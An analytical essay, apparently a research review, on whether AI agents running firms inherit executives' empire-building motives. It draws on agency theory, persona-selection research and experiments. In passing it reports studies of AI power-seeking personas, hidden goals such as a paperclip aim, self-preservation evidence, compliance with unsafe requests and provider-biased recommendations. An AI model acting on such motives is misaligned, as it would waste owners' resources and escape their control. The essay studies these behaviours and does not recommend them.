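# Do Language-Model Agents Inherit the Motives of Human Managers from Human Text?

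## What managerial motives are, and how language models learn from human text

A managerial motive is a reason for acting that a company's managers have but its owners do not share, such as status, power, pay, job security or an easy life. Economists began studying these motives seriously in the 1930s, when salaried executives who owned little of the companies they ran had gained control of many large American companies. The best-known suspicion about such executives is that they engage in what economists call empire-building, making their firms bigger than the owners would want because they themselves gain from size.

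The same suspicion now arises about software. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers use these models to build AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money and operating other programs. An AI agent can run at least a small business. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about executives, so a model that can write like a chief executive might also act on a chief executive's motives. Whether it does depends partly on what those motives are, and economists disagree about them more than the phrase "empire-building" suggests.

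### Principals and agents

Adam Smith outlined the problem in 1776. He wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money and cannot be expected to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own, so "negligence and profusion" must follow. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which gave the problem its modern form, opens with that passage.

They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves handing over some decisions. Shareholders are principals in this sense and the chief executive is their agent. If both sides maximize their own utility, there is good reason to think the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits, pay schemes and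 operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees against harmful behavior. Some divergence usually remains even so, and they call its money value the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

All of this assumes that the agent has interests of its own. Jensen and Meckling could assume this because their agents were people. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen's work, presents his central idea as being that individuals pursue their own objectives, that these objectives conflict, and that organizations have to manage the conflicts to keep their costs down. An agent without objectives of its own would still make mistakes and misread instructions, but better incentives would not fix these errors.

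### What economists think managers want

Agency theory does not specify the agent's interests. Several economists had tried to do so before 1976, and one of the earliest formal attempts came largely from an exchange of letters.

In January 1958 William Baumol and John Kenneth Galbraith were arguing about why large companies in concentrated industries do not charge the most profitable price. *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) reconstructs the argument from Galbraith's archive. Baumol had proposed in a draft that managers try to maximize sales revenue. Galbraith replied that the draft was inconsistent because it assumed firms put sales first when setting prices but profits first when deciding on investments. Four days later Baumol conceded that sales and profits could not both come first. As a compromise, he proposed that firms maximize sales revenue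 as long as profit does not fall below some minimum. This idea became the core of his 1959 book, *Business Behavior, Value and Growth*.

Baumol gave two kinds of reason for the hypothesis. The first was that a firm whose sales decline loses market power, and its customers, retailers and sources of capital turn away from it. An owner could accept this reason without suspecting managers of self-interest. The second was that managers have a personal stake in sales, because the size of the firm, unlike its profit, directly affects their salaries and the range of activities they control. A manager who pushes for sales may therefore be serving the firm, himself, or both, and we can't tell which from the push alone. Robin Marris later replaced sales with growth and treated the risk of takeover as a limit on how far managers could go. Galbraith stressed executives' wish for autonomy, which low earnings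 endanger by giving outsiders a reason to interfere.

Oliver Williamson later recalled, in *Microanalytic Business History*, that in his 1964 dissertation he had assumed that managers were often in effective control and maximized their own utility, in which profit was only one item. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, identifies the two items Williamson added as spending on staff and spending on "emoluments", the comforts and perks that executives receive through the company. Williamson (1972) calls this taste for particular costs "expense preference". A manager with this preference can satisfy it by adding head-office staff, without building another factory.

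Machlup was skeptical about how much such accounts could explain. He listed everything that might please a manager, from market share and research budgets to a chauffeur, conferences at resorts and free time, and concluded that a utility function with so many terms would predict very little. He also thought that the opportunity to act on a motive mattered as much as the motive. Where newcomers and aggressive rivals keep a firm under constant pressure, anything less than the highest obtainable profit falls below the normal rate of return, and a firm whose manager pursues other goals soon fails. On this view, managers have discretion only where competition is weak. Machlup even allowed that hired managers might be more single-minded about profit than owners, who are freer to pursue other interests.

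Williamson came to doubt the importance of his early theory of managerial discretion after reading the business historian Alfred Chandler. He concluded from Chandler's work that large companies had found an internal check on managers by splitting into divisions under a general office, which monitored each division's results and moved cash to better uses.

The version that entered corporate finance came from Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Free cash flow, as Jensen defines it, is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, that is, every project worth more than it costs after allowing for the cost of capital. Owners want that money paid out. Managers have several reasons to keep it:

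- Paying it out shrinks the resources under their control, and with them their power.
- A firm that needs money later must go back to the capital markets, where investors will examine its plans before they pay for them.
- Executive pay rises with growth in sales.
- Companies tend to reward middle managers with promotions more than with yearly bonuses, and a firm that promotes people must keep creating posts to promote them into.

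The last of these does not depend on an ambitious executive, since the reward system creates the pressure to grow. Jensen expected the problem to be worst in firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, where managers would spend the surplus on low-return projects and bad acquisitions. His main remedy was debt, which commits a firm to pay out cash.

### The size of the distortion

A little arithmetic makes the idea exact. Suppose that an investment of I gives the owners a value of

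V(I) = 20I − I²

An extra unit of investment adds 20 − 2I, which shrinks as I grows and reaches zero at I = 10. Value there is 100, the most the owners can get. Now let the manager choose I, and suppose the manager cares about V as the owners do but also gains a private benefit b from every unit invested. The manager then maximizes

V(I) + bI = (20 + b)I − I²

which peaks at I = 10 + b/2. With b = 0 the manager picks 10, just as the owners would. With b = 4 the manager picks 12, and value falls to 240 − 144 = 96. The manager comes out ahead all the same: 96 plus a private benefit of 48 makes 144, whereas staying at 10 would have given 100 plus 40. In general the owners lose b²/4. A faint taste for size is therefore almost free (b = 1 costs them a quarter of a unit), while a strong one is expensive (b = 10 takes investment to 15 and costs 25).

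Empire-building is investment beyond the owners' optimum, here the excess of 12 over 10. Growth alone is not empire-building. If a new market opens and the 20 in the formula becomes 30, the best investment for the owners rises to 15, and a manager with b = 0 who expands from 10 to 15 has done what they wanted. Calling an expansion excessive therefore requires some idea of the owners' optimum.

We also can't infer a manager's motive from an investment of 12. A perfectly loyal manager who overrates the firm's prospects, and believes that V is 24I − I², chooses 12. So does Baumol's manager, who wants only size but has to keep value at 96 or above, because 12 is the largest investment that meets that floor. Or suppose a lazy manager counts the personal effort and unpleasantness of each unit of change in investment, up or down, as a loss of 4. He would leave investment at 12 if his predecessor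 had set it there. He would also leave it at 8, where value is again 96. To tell these managers apart, someone has to change their circumstances and observe what they do. This could mean correcting the optimist's forecast, raising the floor on value, or starting the lazy manager at a different level of investment.

### What studies of managers have found

Jensen's own evidence came mostly from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then demand fell, leaving the companies with excess capacity and a great deal of cash. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. The companies kept drilling, and Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent on exploration and development returned from less than 60 cents to 90 cents in present value. He also cites a study by John McConnell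 and Chris Muscarella of announcements made from 1975 to 1981, which found that share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more spending on exploration, but tended to rise when industrial firms announced more investment. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon a maker of office equipment, and the industry's acquisitions of this type were among the least successful of the decade.

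This fits a positive b well, but optimism could also explain it, since oil executives who expected prices to recover would have drilled too. Jensen grants that bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry, accounts for part of the losses on acquisitions. He also chose the industry in which his theory should work best. The evidence on takeovers in general is more mixed. *Tobin's q, agency costs and corporate control*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, found that some takeovers create value, apparently because the target had been wasting money, and others destroy it because the bidder was wasting money. The difference in returns was as much as 10 percent.

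A test on ordinary managers requires a change that weakens owners' control over some firms but not others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' performance. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used changes in American state law. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws, which made hostile takeovers harder by barring a raider from merging with the target or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board agreed. Managers who fear takeovers less are freer to do what they prefer. The laws apply by state of incorporation, not by where a firm operates. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare how two plants in New York changed when Delaware passed its law in 1988, if one belonged to a Delaware corporation and the other to a California corporation. Local booms and slumps would affect both plants. Their data covered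 American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995, with about 224,000 yearly observations of plants.

Protected firms did not grow, although they should have if their managers were straining to build empires. Before the laws, a plant typically had about a 9 percent chance of closing or changing hands in a given year, and protection lowered that chance by roughly 2 percentage points. But the rate at which firms added plants, normally between 6 and 7 percent a year, fell by nearly as much, and both construction and acquisitions declined. Capital spending and the overall size of firms did not change measurably. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar workers. Productivity slipped, and return on capital fell by a little under one percentage point.

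Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and a fight with the union, opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business, and paying higher wages helps avoid conflict with workers. Of Smith's two vices, negligence and profusion, this is closer to negligence.

One of their results points the other way. Employment in head offices and other administrative establishments rose by about 8 to 11 percent in protected firms, which they describe as the only active empire-building they found. The estimate is imprecise and comes from only four years of census data, but it is what Williamson's theory predicts: executives gave themselves a larger and better-paid staff while leaving the factories alone.

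Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used the same laws to examine Machlup's point about competition. After a law passed, operating performance dropped significantly in industries with little competition, but they found no significant effect in competitive industries. Wages, input costs and overhead rose only where competition was weak, and they too interpreted the pattern as a preference for the quiet life.

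Legal scholars have criticized this whole line of research, arguing that boards already had other ways to block a hostile bid, so the laws may have changed little. Later work in finance accepts part of this criticism, namely that how much a law protects a firm depends on the firm's other defenses. The quiet life is thus a serious rival to empire-building as an explanation, but it has not been shown to replace it. Some managers may want a quiet life and others an empire. A 1989 study by Wilbur Lewellen, Claudio Loderer and Ahron Rosenfeld found that share prices reacted worst to acquisitions when the bidding firm's managers owned little stock. Its sample overrepresents empire-builders because, as Bertrand and Mullainathan note, it included only firms that made acquisitions.

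This dispute matters for language models because a model that had faithfully absorbed the average manager's motives might not expand a firm at all. It might keep a failing product line because closing it is unpleasant. But the managers described in a model's training text are not average. Journalists and biographers write about people who buy companies, and rarely about executives who leave their plants as they found them. The written record therefore probably oversamples empire-builders, for the same reason that a study of acquisitions does.

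### How a language model learns from text

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human-written text. It assigns a probability to every candidate, and the training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what the writer actually wrote more likely next time. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any document plausibly.

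During pretraining, a language model learns what a chief executive is by predicting text, without being told explicitly. A letter to shareholders that opens by praising a bold acquisition will continue differently from an auditor's report on the same deal, so the model predicts better if it infers from the opening lines what sort of person is writing and what that person wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, which researchers call personas, each with characteristic traits and aims. These include the acquisitive tycoon, the cautious family owner, and the economist who disapproves of tycoons, since the training text includes critics of empire-building as well as empire-builders. A freshly pretrained model has no settled persona and continues whatever document it receives.

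Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable product. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies, then have it produce many attempts. Human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as software tests, score these attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One result is a default character, the assistant persona, which is helpful and polite and answers users' questions. Some researchers hold that post-training mostly selects and refines this character from those the model learned in pretraining, a view known as the persona selection model. Post-training can also reward tendencies that belong to no particular human character. If graders favor longer reports, the model will write longer reports, regardless of what a human author would do.

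The human reasons for empire-building do not literally apply to a language model, which draws no salary, has no career to protect and gains no social standing when its employer grows. If a model overinvests, some cause other than the pay that Baumol and Jensen had in mind must take the place of b.

### The question in terms of b

A language model that runs a firm and chooses I may act as if b were above zero, investing 12 where the owners would want 10. A single investment of 12 cannot show this, for the reasons already given. If the model has only misjudged V, it needs better forecasts, not better incentives. If it still overinvests when it has the facts right, the excess could have any of four sources.

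The model may be imitating executives. It has learned from human text to predict how ambitious executives behave, so when given an executive's role it would adopt their ambition as well as their vocabulary. Economists' suspicion of managers would then apply fairly directly to machines, because the machines would have inherited the motive behind it.

What looks like a private benefit, b, may come from the model's instructions. If an owner tells a model to maximize revenue, as Baumol's firm does, a model that does so is obeying the owner. In that case b is part of the objective the owner assigned, so it isn't a private benefit.

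A model might keep adding projects when the firm should stop because post-training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks and doing more of whatever the graders counted. This could happen without the model copying any executive.

Or the model may want resources instrumentally, because they help with some other goal. Cash and capacity are useful for nearly anything, so any manager who cares only about the firm's survival has reason to stockpile them. Baumol's remark that a shrinking firm loses its customers and its sources of capital is an argument of this type, and it doesn't assume that managers are vain.

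All four could produce the same 12, but they should respond differently when conditions change. A new instruction from the owner ought to remove an excess that came from the old instruction, but it may do little to change a habit fixed by training. An imitated ambition should vary with the character the model is playing, so that the same model invests less as a cautious trustee than as a celebrated dealmaker. An instrumental motive should fade once extra resources no longer help with the goal. The question is whether a model in charge of a firm acts as if b were above zero and, if it does, how much of that b comes from imitation, instructions, training and instrumental reasoning.

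## The case that models inherit executives' ambitions

The case that models imitate executives' motives starts from what a model has to learn in order to predict text, and it runs in five steps:

1. What people write and do depends on what they want. A model that predicts text about people well must therefore represent their aims.
2. Pretraining text comes from, and describes, an enormous variety of people. A pretrained model can therefore simulate an enormous variety of personas, each with its own aims.
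3. Post-training and context make some of those personas likelier than others. (The context is all the text in front of the model, including its instructions and whatever it has already written.)
4. A context that gives the model an executive's job makes executive-like personas likelier, and many of the executives in human text are ambitious for size, status and power.
5. The persona's aims guide the model's actions. If the model controls a budget, it spends the money as that persona would.

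Researchers have argued for every step except the one about executives, which is an inference from their work. The conclusion about managers depends on that step.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace the idea to the "simulator" view, which a writer known as janus put forward in 2022. It describes a pretrained model as something that produces characters but is not a character itself. One prompt might produce a knowledgeable physician, and another a paranoid conspiracy theorist. On this view, only the characters can have ambitions.

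In the same year, Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a program can learn about people's aims from their text alone, because beliefs and aims leave traces in what people write and picking up those traces improves prediction. He demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and didn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When he set the model's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that type's statements 89 percent of the time.

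Those authors had beliefs but no aims, so Andreas turned to a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit inside the model tracked whether the reviewer meant to praise or criticize the product, although the model had never seen a star rating. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews favorable or hostile. Andreas concluded that models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these then shape what the models write. He explicitly denied that this makes them human-like in general.

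Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, added that a model does not settle on one character in advance. They compared it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and asks for the solution several times, the model may name a different object each time. Similarly, many characters are possible at the start, and everything the model writes rules some of them out. An ambitious executive might therefore emerge only gradually, as early decisions narrow down what sort of person is making them.

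They also answered the objection that playing a part is harmless. A model may have access to e-mail or a bank account, and someone it tricks into sending real money loses that money even if the model was only playing a role. Similarly, a model that buys a company while playing an executive spends as much of the shareholders' money as it would if it sincerely wanted the company.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about pretrained models and thought it unclear how far their account would hold after further training. Firms, however, will mostly use post-trained models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the AI company Anthropic's blog, extended the account to those models.

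One example from Marks and colleagues is a short story that a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from its opening. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as a vice president. David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months and sees it as the chance of his career. He puts his ambitions ahead of his friend and gives Linda a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little hope. Marks and colleagues note that completing this story requires modeling what both characters believe and want. David's motive is career ambition, which is one component of managerial motives, though here it harms a friend rather than an employer. The story shows that the model can represent such ambition, but not that the model has it, since the model also represented Linda's motives.

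According to *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over possible characters, or personas. Post-training then supplies evidence about which of them the assistant is. When developers reward a reply, characters who would have given it become more likely and the others less likely. The result is still a distribution, so context can keep shifting it after training. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the assistant character would do.

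Some of their evidence is behavioral. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The clothing had nothing to do with running the business. Marks and colleagues hypothesize that models make such remarks because they fill out the assistant with material from human characters. Other evidence comes from inside models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for personality traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on an internal direction that tracks how much a model favors a task. When the model plays the ordinary assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing e-mail. When the model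 adopts an evil persona, the same direction responds strongly to phishing. What the model favors therefore seems to depend on which character it is playing, as the last step of the argument requires.

Marks and colleagues expect that, if the theory is right, dangerous behavior will arise from familiar traits "like ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment" rather than from alien drives. They present this as good news, because researchers know what such traits look like and can search for them inside a model. But recognizing a trait may not be enough to prevent harm, since shareholders have long been able to recognize ambitious executives and this has not always helped them.

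Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar point a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. He suggested that a model might seek power because it had acquired a power-hungry personality from fiction or other text, without calculating that power would be useful. Such a motive would be inherited rather than instrumental. But Amodei was concerned that AI might turn against humanity, and he did not discuss whether it would overpay for acquisitions.

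### How a prompt changes the mixture

A formula for a weighted average captures the idea that many personas remain possible at once:

P(text | context) = Σ P(persona | context) · P(text | persona, context)

The probability that a model produces a given text is a sum over all personas of how likely each persona is, multiplied by the probability that it would write that text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version of this formula, in which the hidden variable is the speaker's whole state, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

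Suppose that ambitious personas start with 30 percent of the weight and all others share the remaining 70 percent. An owner then writes a prompt that introduces the model as the founder and chief executive of a fast-growing group. Suppose that text like this is four times likelier to appear around ambitious characters than around the others. By Bayes' rule, the share of ambitious personas becomes

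(0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63

One sentence of scene-setting has roughly doubled the probability of an ambitious persona, which was 30 percent. If ambitious personas approve a doubtful acquisition 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, the chance of approval rises from 38 percent (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) to about 58 percent.

The shift can also reinforce itself. Once the model approves an acquisition, the approval becomes part of its context. Ambitious personas are four times as likely as others to approve a deal, so their share rises again, to about 87 percent, and the chance that the model approves a second doubtful deal rises to about 72 percent. If it had refused the first deal, their share would have dropped back to 30 percent. Two copies of one model with identical instructions could therefore end up acting like quite different executives because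 they happened to decide an early deal differently.

This matters for measuring b, the manager's private benefit from each unit of investment. If 63 percent of a model's runs invest 12, as the manager with b = 4 did, and 37 percent invest the owners' 10, the average is about 11.3. Someone who looked only at that average would infer a b of about 2.5, although no run invested as a manager with that b would. An instruction to grow, by contrast, should push every run in the same direction.

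The 30 percent and the factor of four are invented, and the argument depends heavily on the real values. The starting share depends on the people in the training text and on how post-training has changed the mix. The factor depends on how strongly having an executive's job correlates with having an executive's ambition.

### Which executives the text depicts

Shanahan and colleagues name novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles among the sources of a model's characters. Executives appear in all of these, but with different motives. Without a survey of the executives in training text, the best guide to what a model might learn from each kind of writing is its purpose.

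Executives write memoirs to explain their success, and growth makes a better story than restraint. They seldom admit that they wanted a bigger company for its own sake, and usually present expansion as vision or as something the firm badly needed. A model would learn from such books to pursue size and to describe this as serving the owners. Shareholder letters and interviews probably teach a model to talk this way more than to pursue size, because chief executives have good reason to sound like loyal agents when they speak to investors.

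Journalists describe the motives that executives leave out. Their accounts of takeovers, often written after the deal has gone wrong, dwell on rivalry, vanity and the wish to run something larger. A model could learn from these accounts how overreaching executives behave and how their deals tend to turn out. Novels and films make the motives more extreme, because a plot needs conflict and a boss who wants everything provides it. If a model has picked up an executive's megalomania, fiction is the most likely source.

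Business school case studies have the reader decide what a manager should do. Most of the reasoning in them concerns what is good for the firm, so they should teach models something closer to loyalty. But they are biased toward action, because a manager who rightly changes nothing gives a class little to discuss.

Governance codes and finance textbooks oppose executives' ambitions, but they may not stop a model from learning them. A model could learn the character of a conscientious director from a code that sets out what directors owe to shareholders. Textbooks explain why managers hoard cash and overpay for acquisitions, and they condemn both. From such a textbook, a model can learn that economists disapprove of empire-building and that managers do it anyway. The disapproval helps it predict what an economist will write next, but to predict a manager it needs to know that managers overinvest.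 Training on agency theory might therefore make a model more inclined to expand the firm when it plays a manager, and more critical of expansion when it plays a professor of finance.

Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about fictional AIs, many of which are villains. They propose adding stories in which AIs behave admirably to the training text. By the same reasoning, descriptions of executives who return surplus cash to the owners should do more good than criticism of executives who keep it. However, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that values placed in pretraining text affected behavior mainly after further training had elicited them.

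A post-trained model has learned that the assistant is an AI, so when it runs a firm it may draw on stories about machines as well as stories about tycoons. One stock character in those stories is an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. In one example from Marks and colleagues, someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training encouraged this goal. A model that ran a factory as that character would expand it beyond anything Baumol had in mind, and would have inherited the motive from human stories about AI rather than from human managers.

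### From an executive's job to an executive's character

Andreas claims that models infer something of the aims behind a text. Shanahan and colleagues claim that a pretrained model plays characters and that its acts in character have real effects. Marks and colleagues claim that the assistant persona's traits largely determine what an AI assistant does, though they are unsure how complete this account is, because some goal-directed behavior might come from outside any persona. None of them makes a claim about empire-building. The weakest step in the argument is the further assumption that a model given a chief executive's job takes on a chief executive's desire to expand the company.

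One difficulty is that people with the same job can have very different personalities. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits leaves most of a person unspecified, so two runs from the same description can produce incompatible people. A "chief executive" could be an acquisitive tycoon, a cautious heir or an accountant promoted to the job. Kang and colleagues recommend using a long life story to make a model portray one particular person, but an owner's instructions to a model running a warehouse are unlikely to include one. If the owner does write about bold moves and rapid growth, the owner has asked for expansion, and the model may pursue it without having inherited any ambition.

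Post-training may also break the link between context and character. Kang and colleagues argue that developers train an assistant to keep one consistent voice, so its personality is largely independent of context, although context still determines things such as goals. In the example above, this kind of post-training might cut the starting share of ambitious personas from 30 percent to, say, 3 percent. A prompt with the same factor of four would then raise the share only to 11 percent. Post-training would also move the factor closer to one, and a factor of one means the prompt has no effect on the share.

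Their evidence supports part of this. They compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training, using five collections of conversations. The pretrained versions predicted human replies about as well as their own output. The post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well, which suggests that they had moved away from the full range of human speakers. But the models were fairly small and the text was ordinary conversation, so the comparison doesn't test whether a post-trained model changes character when it is put in charge of a company. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) also reports that training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. Training could therefore either weaken or strengthen the effect of ambition.

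An attempt to build artificial chief executives gives little support to the claim that models take on executives' motives from text. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) collected annual-report statements, interviews and news articles for 25 heads of drug and biotechnology companies. Software scored each executive's texts for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. The researchers then had a language model play each executive and fill in a questionnaire about the same values. When the model had only the executive's texts, its answers showed little consistent relation to the scores. When it was given the scores and basic biographical facts, its answers correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 on four of the five values, but this mostly shows that the model could follow a description.

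I would not draw strong conclusions from the failure, for two reasons. The benchmark was a program's analysis of public statements rather than the executives' own answers, and the model looked the texts up in files instead of learning them in training.

 The failure is therefore weak evidence against the step, and the study offers none in its favor.

Other results suggest that a role does change a model's behavior. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research in which models talked to each other as managers and employees, or as principals and teachers. The models in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with unsafe requests from their superiors. But deferring to a superior is very different from wanting a higher position. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models respond to explicit instructions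 about authority without the deeper social reasoning behind human hierarchies.

The closest parallel to the managerial case is an experiment that gave models the role of low-level workers. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* ran 3,680 sessions in which models from three companies were told they were "Worker C" on a team that summarized documents. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. After these repeated rejections, models expressed slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2 to 5 percent on a seven-point scale, though nobody had told them to be resentful. The paper suggests that the models were adopting the personas of people who do grinding work. If drudgery can bring out a worker's grievances, an executive's role might bring out an executive's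 ambitions.

But the same experiment also varied pay, the manager's politeness and the threat of replacement, and none of these made much difference. Imitation does not easily explain this, because human writing about work is full of complaints about unfair pay and rude bosses. The changes the experiment measured were in survey answers and written notes, and none of the models had a budget to spend.

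## The case that such motives are shallow or absent

A language model given the role of chief executive may not acquire a chief executive's motives. Skeptics can make three separate claims. The first is that the motives are absent, because a model gains nothing from a larger firm and so has no private benefit to pursue. The second is that they are shallow. A model can talk ambitiously when prompted, but the ambition doesn't last, changes with the wording and isn't strong enough for the model to sacrifice anything for it. The third is that post-training has replaced them with those of a helpful professional, whose typical fault is agreeing too readily. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the others, since a model that gains nothing from a larger firm might still pursue growth stubbornly.

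### Nothing to gain

A model has no pay, standing or career that could grow with the firm, and some legal scholars have asked what that means for the law of agency. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper written for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, points out that this law developed with self-interested people in mind. Brokers and lawyers stay loyal to their clients partly because they could otherwise lose their reputations, incomes or licenses. AI agents have "no self-preserving motives or reputational stakes", so they are neither tempted to betray a client nor afraid of what they would lose by doing so. A later version of the paper, *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes the same argument. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that it is unclear how anyone could impose a fine or a social sanction on an AI agent.

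Even if AI agents lack these motives, they may not be loyal to the owners they work for. Cheong and colleagues describe how a company that provides a model can build its own commercial interests into it. They cite a test of 23 models by Wu and colleagues, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. An owner whose AI manager favored the provider's business partners would have a familiar agency problem, except that the private benefit would go to the provider rather than the manager.

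The argument that models lack such motives has a gap, because imitation or training could still give a model a b above zero. Refuting the claim that the motives are absent would require evidence that a model has a consistent preference that neither its instructions nor its owners' interests explain.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing this. The researchers offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They usually favored the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing a list, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then composed questions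 that this writing would naturally answer. Nearly every model preferred those questions to every category of real ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that training explains these tastes, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

Models therefore seem to have some preferences of their own. But a dislike of long lists is closer to the preference for a quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan found than to empire-building. The models also preferred professional and technical work to real estate, retail and finance. If they kept that preference as managers, it might change which businesses a firm entered without making the firm larger. The stakes were also low, because no owner had asked for the longer list and a model lost nothing by picking the shorter one.

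Researchers have also looked for something like a wish for job security. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating means that the evidence points toward the trait but comes from narrow and artificial experiments, not that the trait is unlikely.

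### Ambition that ends with the session

Suppose a model managing a chain of warehouses writes on Monday that it will make the company the largest in the region, and on Tuesday the firm's software opens a new session. Running a model does not change it, so the ambition carries over only if a person or program includes Monday's text in the new session. A human executive, by contrast, would still have the ambition even if she lost her written record of it.

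Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, call this property statelessness and list three others that make a model's aims unstable. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could produce an acquisition in one run and a dividend in the next. Small changes in wording can have large effects. And a model knows the firm only through text, so a misleading description of a half-empty warehouse can change what it tries to do. They argue that anything we treat as an agent should stay recognizably the same during a session (continuity) and between sessions (persistence), and should not contradict itself (consistency). They think AI agents struggle with all three.

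Philosophers disagree about how much continuity a model has within a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch calls the character we seem to talk to a "persisting interlocutor illusion" because he sees little besides the transcript connecting one step of a model's computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step is also linked to earlier ones, because the model retrieves internal results it computed for the earlier words. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the 101st word or word-piece draws on 64,000 such links. A motive could therefore last through a long conversation in a richer form than the transcript records. But the links do not extend to a new conversation, so this reply does not show that a motive could persist from one conversation to the next.

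Shanahan and colleagues say that a conversational model is role-play "all the way down", with nothing behind the characters that uses them for its own ends. They also ask whether a model playing a character afraid of death would try to save the hardware, the process serving every current user, or the single conversation. Empire-building raises a similar puzzle. An executive who wants a bigger company usually wants to be the one running it, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a model whose copies staff every department. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is less dismissive. It argues that models represent the world internally, but leaves open whether their outputs are stable enough to explain as the pursuit of goals.

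An experiment on beliefs gives the skeptics some support. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had a model play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin. They made it assert false things that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light. Then they told it that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. After training on 300 in-character answers for each role, the model took on the character's identity in 98 percent of checks but stood by the false claims only 14 percent of the time. It often retracted them without dropping the character. Similarly, a model playing a tycoon might announce a takeover in character but abandon it as soon as a director asked whether it was sure, whereas real tycoons tend to argue.

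But more thorough training changed the result. When Sturgeon and colleagues wrote out each character's worldview, trained the model toward it and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself, the model defended the false claims 62 percent of the time. Another model they tested, which had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, defended false statements 56 percent of the time. The comparison with managers is loose, because a belief about the ether is different from a desire to run a larger firm. Still, the results suggest that how deeply a model holds a character depends on how the character was induced. Merely telling a model that it is the chief executive would probably produce a shallow character, while training it to be a particular chief executive might produce a deeper one.

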